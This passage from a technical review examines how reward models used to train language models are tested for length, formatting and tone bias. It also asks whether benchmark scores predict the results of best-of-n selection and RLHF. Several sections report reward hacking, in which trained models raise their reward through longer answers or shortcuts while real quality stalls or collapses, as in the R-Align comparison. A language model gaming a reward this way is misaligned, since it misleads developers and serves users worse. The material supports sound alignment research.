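*RATE* (2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately irrelevant property, whether a text starts with a vowel. One text that did so also contained typing errors and scored −7.6. A language model rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. *RATE* corrects for this by rewriting the rewrite to start with a vowel again, then comparing the two rewritten versions. The second rewrite also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost roughly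 $60.

Bharadwaj and colleagues built their test of five features in this way, and also used it to judge a correction. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to have it, and trained the reward models further on the results. The models' average score on RewardBench barely changed. On the test's edited pairs, their disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

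The two increases are overcorrections. Before the extra training, the models favoured lists about as much as people did and favoured flattery less, so penalising either moved the models further from people. Counting every drop in these preferences as progress would have given five successes. The human votes set the target at the level of preference people showed, rather than at zero, though with 100 pairs per feature the smaller changes could be due to chance.

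Cue edits measure only bias. To see whether judgement has improved, a developer also needs edits that make the content worse and keep the cue fixed. If the new version of a model reacts less to length edits than the old one, and no more to content edits, its bias has changed. If it reacts more to content edits, it has become better at judging the kind of error those edits introduced. Because models score on different scales, the fairest comparison is how often an edit reverses the model's choice between two answers.

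### From an association in the data to a cue the model uses

All of these tests need someone to name the cue first. Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this with the automatic search that they also ran on RewardBench 2. Their full method, UNMASK, goes on to check whether a model uses the patterns that the search finds. They ran the full sequence on text classifiers, not on reward models:

1. **Discovery:** A language model proposes surface patterns, and a statistical test checks whether each one is associated with a label.
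2. **Replication:** The patterns must pass again on held-out examples, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both rounds.
3. **Screening:** Among examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, the classifier's predictions show whether it follows the pattern unusually often. These examples play the role of opposed pairs.
4. **Causal check:** A language model edits examples to remove the pattern, and a second one confirms that the correct label still holds. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

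On the language inference dataset MNLI, the first two stages cut 625 proposals to ten. One person audited 100 edited examples, half from MNLI and half from a set of online comments, and found that 94 had kept their correct label and 98 no longer contained the pattern.

The last stage matters most when the pattern is part of what the label means. On two sets of film reviews, words such as "stupid" and "superb" had average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these word patterns occurred often enough to test, but none passed the causal check, and the average drop in probability was below one point for each. The classifier evidently relied on the overall sentiment, which the edits preserved, rather than on those particular words. Training it to ignore them barely changed its accuracy (91.9%, compared with 92.1%).

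A failed check is weaker evidence when the sample is small. The MNLI pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed for both classifiers, even though removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than two patterns that passed for BERT (6.8 and 6.7 points). It failed where they passed because only 27 edited examples were available, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The failed check therefore doesn't establish that the classifiers ignore this pattern.

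The causal check also removed several patterns at once when they occurred in the same text, so its estimate for any one pattern may be too high. In the set of online comments, all ten patterns passed this check for BERT, but one failed when the researchers removed it alone.

For a reward model, the same sequence would use the score gap in place of the classifier's probability.

### Which figure to report

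Worst-group accuracy is a common alternative to the average. Ravuru and Srivastava used it for classifiers that detect toxic comments, with sixteen groups defined by whether the comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. BERT was right on 92.6% of comments overall but only 59.0% in its worst group. Retraining the final layer on balanced groups raised accuracy in the worst group to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy to 91.0%.

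When the two sides are equally difficult, worst-group accuracy is highest at b = 0. Reversing a bias doesn't raise it, because that only changes which group is worst. But shrinking the bias does, even if judgement stays the same. With q = 1, worst-group accuracy rises from 50% at b = 1 to 84.1% at b = 0. When there are many groups, noise also makes the measured worst-group accuracy too low on average. If sixteen groups all had the same true accuracy, each measured with a standard error of 3 points, the lowest measurement would be about 5 points too low on average.

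Accuracy on the other groups should still be reported alongside worst-group accuracy. When a different correction method used groups based on UNMASK's patterns, the resulting classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% when the groups were based on single words, all of them insults. The first classifier was more accurate in all eight groups of harmless comments and less accurate in all eight groups of toxic ones. The two classifiers therefore differed mainly in bias, meaning how readily they called a comment toxic.

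A simpler choice is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the cue favours the right answer and pairs where it favours the wrong one. The *Bias Fitting* paper did this for about 5,000 test pairs. The longer answer was the chosen one in 58% of them. The paper's method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve of score against length and then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. The table compares FiMi-RM with ordinary training, the length penalty and ODIN, which Bu and colleagues also tested. All figures are percentages.

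| Training | Qwen 7B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Gemma 9B: all | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The overall accuracies for each base model differ by less than 1.5 points, so they show almost none of the change. The gap between the two sides fell from 24 to 8 points on Qwen and from 33 to 3 on Gemma. The researchers argue that the lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was chosen doesn't mean the model lost ability, because a model could get all of those pairs right by length alone. The figures support this for Qwen, where estimated content sensitivity q is 0.52 both before and after. But a small gap isn't enough to show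 better judgement, since a model that guessed at random would have no gap. It needs to be reported with accuracy on matched pairs, which the paper doesn't include.

A related method corrects language models' win rates for answer length. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates for the AlpacaEval benchmark in 2024. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, with the length difference as one input, and use it to predict how often the model would win if the two answers were equally long. The *Bias Fitting* paper used this figure in 2025, and Lamparth and colleagues adjusted for length in their 2026 comparisons.

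The correction aims to compare answers as if they were equally long, so a judge's preference for long answers shouldn't help a model that writes them. It doesn't correct for formatting or tone, and it can remove credit for useful detail that adds length. It can also change a ranking, as in the *Bias Fitting* results for Qwen. The model trained with the length penalty had a higher raw win rate than the one trained without it (62.9% against 61.7%) but a lower corrected one (57.7% against 58.6%). With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, differences of about a point are too small to show which model was better.

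### Tests made only of opposed pairs

Some recent benchmarks include only pairs in which the cue points the wrong way. Such a test readily exposes a bias in the expected direction, but a model can also do well on it by having the opposite bias. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of four invented models, calculated with the earlier formulas.

| Model | q | b | Aligned | Matched | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
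| Favours long answers | 0.5 | +0.8 | 90.3 | 69.1 | 38.2 |
| Unbiased | 0.5 | 0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Favours short answers | 0.5 | −0.8 | 38.2 | 69.1 | 90.3 |
| Strongly favours short answers, ignores content | 0 | −3 | 0.1 | 50.0 | 99.9 |

A developer who saw only the last column would pick the model that ignores content.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which creates its opposed pairs by editing. For cues such as length, formatting and confident tone, a language model removes the cue from the chosen answer and adds it to the rejected one. The benchmark includes an edited pair only if a stronger model's verdict on it matches the original human preference. The main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct choices that become wrong after the edit.

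Reward models with nearly the same ordinary accuracy can have very different sensitivity rates on the benchmark. Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.0% and 83.1% on the unedited pairs, but their sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%. On the length edits alone, the rates were 15.5% and 38.2%.

But the sensitivity rate counts changes in only one direction. For the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, the edits turned 270 right choices into wrong ones and 200 wrong choices into right ones, out of 3,004 pairs. Its sensitivity rate is 11.4%, but its accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.0%. Some of the 270 reversals probably came from the rewriting itself, not the cue. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias. Zhou and colleagues report both counts and McNemar's test, which are more informative than the rate.

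A preference for short answers would lower a model's sensitivity rate on the length edits, because shortening the chosen answer and padding the rejected one would only reinforce the correct choice. Padding the chosen answer and shortening the rejected one would expose this bias.

The benchmark's tests for gender and race add a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the chosen answer but not the rejected one. A reward model may score the chosen answer lower because this opening is irrelevant, regardless of the identity it mentions. Testing the same answer with an equally irrelevant opening that mentions no identity would distinguish this effect from gender or racial bias.

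Liu and colleagues evaluated their correction method, BiasReducer, on three tests of this kind: the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, seven subsets of JudgeBiasBench and their own Arena-StyleConflict. To build Arena-StyleConflict, they took human votes on chat answers and kept 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, but people voted for the shorter one. The rule "prefer the shorter answer" therefore scores 100% on this test. A good model need not come close to 100%, because selecting votes that go against the usual preference for longer answers also selects some careless votes.

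The version of BiasReducer that combines several corrections raised accuracy, averaged over five reward models, by 8.3 points on RM-Bench Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on aligned pairs, so one can't tell from these gains how much the models lost there. RM-Bench also includes Easy and Normal comparisons, which would help to answer this for that benchmark.

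The omission matters more because of how BiasReducer sets the strength of each correction. The method edits the final layer of the reward model. At a strength of 1, the scores no longer correlate with the cue's measured activity on the training data, and higher strengths go past that point. BiasReducer picks the strength that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on a separate validation set by more than 2 points. Because the change in scores is proportional to the strength, this is the largest strength allowed, up to a maximum of 2. The accuracy limit gives some protection, but it applies to total accuracy, so gains on opposed pairs can offset losses on aligned ones.

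For the smallest model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a single correction at strength 1 raised accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict by 4.0 points. At the strength the procedure chose, which was at least 1.5 for length, the gain was 16.4 points, so three quarters of the improvement came from correcting past the point of zero correlation. The corrected model still scored only 39.3%, which means it chose the longer answer in most of these pairs and its overall preference had not reversed there. The procedure doesn't always overshoot. For the 8-billion-parameter GRM model, it chose a strength below 1 and gained 8.4 points, while a strength of 1 would have gained 22.0.

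## What happens to models trained on such a reward?

Reward models with the same benchmark average can produce very different language models. A benchmark tests only which of two fixed answers the reward model scores higher. Training and best-of-n selection search through many answers for whichever scores highest, so a preference for length that lowers a benchmark score by a few points can affect most of the language model's answers.

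### An illustration with sixteen answers

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward, where

reward = quality + b × length

Quality and length vary independently, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of the reward is then √(1 + b²). The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer has these expected values:

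quality = 1.77 / √(1 + b²)

length = 1.77 × b / √(1 + b²)

| b | Quality of the selected answer | Length of the selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| +0.5 | +1.58 | +0.79 |
| +1 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| +2 | +0.79 | +1.58 |

The reward models with b = 1 and b = −1 get the same average on a benchmark that weights aligned and opposed pairs equally. They also improve quality by the same amount, about 30% less than an unbiased model would. But one selects answers 1.25 standard deviations longer than usual, and the other selects answers 1.25 standard deviations shorter.

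The result also depends on the language model. If its answers varied twice as much in length, the quality gain at b = 1 would fall from 1.25 to 0.79, while the benchmark score would stay the same because the benchmark's answers are fixed.

### A modest benchmark gain with large effects

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 700,000 preference pairs, then trained a second version with extra pairs that included answers to other prompts. In the extra pairs, they labelled an answer to the given prompt as better than an answer to a different one, and two off-topic answers as tied, whatever their length or formatting.

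The second version raised the RewardBench average from 80.6 to 84.2. The Chat Hard score rose by 14 points and the Reasoning score fell by 4. The researchers then used both versions to select answers from Gemma 2 9B and to train it with DPO. Win rates are percentages against GPT-4's answers, and length is in characters.

| Use of the reward model | Version | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
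|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 3,072 | 50.1 | 36.9 |
| Best of 8 | Extra pairs | 1,770 | 53.2 | 47.7 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 2,992 | 57.6 | 40.5 |
| Best of 64 | Extra pairs | 1,770 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 2,416 | 41.1 | 33.5 |
| DPO | Extra pairs | 1,723 | 43.3 | 52.5 |

Searching through 64 answers instead of 8 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with the second version but by less than 4 with the first. The larger search didn't make the selected answers longer, as the formula would predict, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

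### Equal averages, different lengths

FsfairX matches the illustration more closely. It scored 71.3% on RM-Bench both with and without the LWR length correction, but the two versions were biased in opposite directions. Shinoda and colleagues used both versions, among other reward models, to label preference data for DPO training. The table gives the trained models' AlpacaEval results. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate, and INF is a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

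| Reward model and correction | Llama 3 8B: length | Win rate | LC | Gemma 2 9B: length | Win rate | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,968 | 32.1 | 26.1 | 1,507 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| GRM, none | 2,193 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 1,779 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,571 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 1,400 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| GRM, LWR | 2,119 | 47.6 | 39.8 | 1,659 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
| GRM, CIRM | 2,201 | 50.1 | 41.9 | 1,739 | 56.6 | 59.2 |
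| FsfairX, none | 2,368 | 49.7 | 37.8 | 1,931 | 58.6 | 55.3 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,881 | 46.9 | 44.0 | 1,611 | 54.6 | 61.0 |
| FsfairX, LWR | 1,929 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 1,522 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 2,345 | 51.2 | 39.5 | 1,923 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| INF, none | 2,201 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 1,919 | 61.5 | 59.0 |

With LWR, answers were about a fifth shorter than with the uncorrected FsfairX. The raw win rate fell by 3 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma, while the length-controlled win rate rose by 5 points for both. Whether the correction helped therefore depends on whether readers benefited from the extra length.

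The corrected FsfairX scored the longer answer higher in only 42% of the preference pairs, but training on its labels didn't make the language models' answers much shorter than before training. INF scored the longer answer higher in 51% of pairs, yet answers grew by 12% for Llama and 27% for Gemma. An even split in the labels evidently isn't enough to keep length stable. DPO often lengthens answers, and the 42% and 51% figures don't measure how much longer the preferred answers were.

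INF had the best scores on both RewardBench (96.6%) and RM-Bench (75.0%). Among the nine versions, it ranked fifth for Llama and sixth for Gemma on length-controlled win rate, though it had Gemma's highest raw win rate. Its RM-Bench results suggest why, since its higher average came from better judgement, with no reduction in bias. By the earlier formulas, its content sensitivity was 0.76, compared with 0.50 and 0.60 for the smaller models, but its cue weight was also slightly higher than theirs, at 0.70.

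Language models judged all these answers, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have biases similar to those of the models they evaluate. The differences are also imprecise, since a win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues, who introduced LWR, also tested their trained models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, such as MMLU and GSM8K. DPO lowered the average score in all four combinations of language model and reward model, but by less when they corrected the rewards. For Gemma with FsfairX, the average fell from 63.7 to 58.9 without a correction and to 60.8 with LWR. Across the four combinations, the average was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher with LWR than with the uncorrected reward. A judge's bias toward short or long answers is unlikely to explain this difference, because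 most of these benchmarks have checkable answers.

### Which side of RM-Bench predicts the result?

RM-Bench scores each of the nine versions in the table separately on Easy (aligned), Normal (matched) and Hard (opposed) comparisons. The next table gives the correlations, calculated from the published figures, between each of these scores and the trained models' win rates.

| RM-Bench score | LC, Llama | LC, Gemma | Raw, Llama | Raw, Gemma |
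|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.33 | −0.46 | +0.24 | +0.65 |
| Normal | +0.04 | −0.26 | +0.39 | +0.52 |
| Hard | +0.40 | +0.45 | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Overall | +0.16 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.39 |

Hard is the best predictor of the length-controlled win rate, while Easy predicts the raw win rate better than Hard does. The overall score is a poor predictor of the length-controlled rate because Easy and Hard correlate with that rate in opposite directions. With only nine versions of three reward models, none of these correlations is statistically significant. But the pattern makes sense, since a reward model that favours long answers does well on Easy and trains a language model that scores well with a judge that also favours them.

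### RewardBench 2 predicts selection better than training

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven test sets. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these test sets. Among the subsets, Factuality was the best predictor overall, while Math predicted results on mathematics and code particularly well. Focus and Ties, the two subsets in which long answers tend to lose, were weaker predictors. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the test sets not directly measuring the skills those subsets test. Six of the seven test sets also mark answers as right or wrong without regard to style, so they would hardly penalise needless length. *RM-Bench* (2024) likewise found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark gave larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

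The relationship was much weaker for training. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The correlations below, calculated from their results, depend heavily on which reward models are included.

| Reward models | Number | Correlation of RewardBench 2 with PPO result |
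|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | +0.72 |
| Without three deliberately bad ones | 14 | −0.72 |
| Only those matched to the language model, without the bad ones | 9 | −0.26 |

The three bad reward models produce the positive correlation, mostly because one of them scored 6.1 on the benchmark and ruined the language model trained with it. The matched reward models came from the same model lineage as the language model and were trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them differed by only 1.2 points in their results. The other five reward models had high benchmark scores but gave worse results, apparently because of their different lineage or training prompts rather than the high scores themselves.

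Factuality scores didn't predict PPO results any better here. PPO training with a reward model that scored 62.9% on Factuality gave a result of 57.0, while training with one that scored 57.3% gave 60.2.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar gap between benchmark scores and training results when it compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat ability. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with the largest.

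### What human votes show

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to label answers from Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a copy of it on each set of labels with DPO. They tested the copies on Chatbot Arena, where users, rather than language models, compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. The copies' ratings, calculated from 12,190 votes, ranged from 1172 to 1216. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original model's 1178.

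Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark built from this work, contains 16,038 human votes and a second set of answers whose correctness can be checked. The reported correlation between its results and the ratings after training is 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings for these models, all of which performed well on RewardBench.

Preference Proxy Evaluations also includes a baseline that judges by length alone. The table compares the baseline's accuracy with how well each part of the benchmark predicts the ratings. The correlations are calculated from the published scores of the nine reward models.

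| Part of the benchmark | Accuracy of judging by length | Correlation with rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes, hard prompts | 60% | 0.71 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 50% | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48% | 0.49 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 31% | 0.41 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 52% | 0.16 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 48% | 0.15 |
| Mean of the five checkable parts | 46% | 0.60 |

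Mathematics predicted the ratings better than the mean of the checkable parts did, and length doesn't help on it. Length barely helps on GPQA either, but GPQA predicted the ratings poorly, so balance alone doesn't make a subset useful. With nine models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9, so this ranking of subsets could easily change.

The human votes predict the final ratings well partly because Arena voters also decided those ratings. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and Markdown, the human-vote scores predicted them slightly less well, while the scores from checkable answers predicted them as well as before. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the best and worst copies only from 44 points to 39, so length and Markdown explain little of the difference in ratings.

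They also put the categories of human votes on a common scale and took a lower quantile across them instead of the average. Accuracy at quantiles near the low end predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.80. They explain this by saying that training can exploit a weakness in any category. This supports reporting something like worst-group accuracy, but the categories are types of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, and don't separate aligned from opposed pairs. The difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is also far too small to matter with nine models.

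Small samples are still common. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. For two other personalised benchmarks, the correlations are between 0.03 and 0.14. All of these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were compared. With so few models, even 0.37 is compatible with no relationship.

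### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B (unrelated to the method above), two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They scored 87.9% and 88.5% respectively on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but the language model's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

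The two reward models differed much more in the reasons they gave than in their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro compared their reasons with reference explanations. Among correct choices on RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match the reference in 20.1% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. In the researchers' example, a model picks a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but justifies the choice by citing the reply's bullet points.

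This fits the idea that training exploits a shortcut that accuracy doesn't reveal, although the written reason for a choice may not be what determined it. It may also have mattered that Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the language model it trained.

A reward model's mistakes also don't all matter equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning and sorted errors by their effect:

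- **Harmful:** A bad answer gets a high reward, so training makes it more common or slows the move towards better ones.
- **Benign:** The error concerns an answer that the language model almost never writes, or leaves a bad answer with a below-average reward.
- **Beneficial:** A mediocre but common answer gets too low a reward, which keeps training from getting stuck on it.

By this account, a bias towards headings does little harm if the language model almost never writes headings, even if the bias causes many wrong rankings on the benchmark. It could do serious harm if the language model uses headings in half its answers. Shang and colleagues therefore developed versions of accuracy that weight each wrong ranking by its likely harm to a particular language model. These measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation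 was sometimes still weak.
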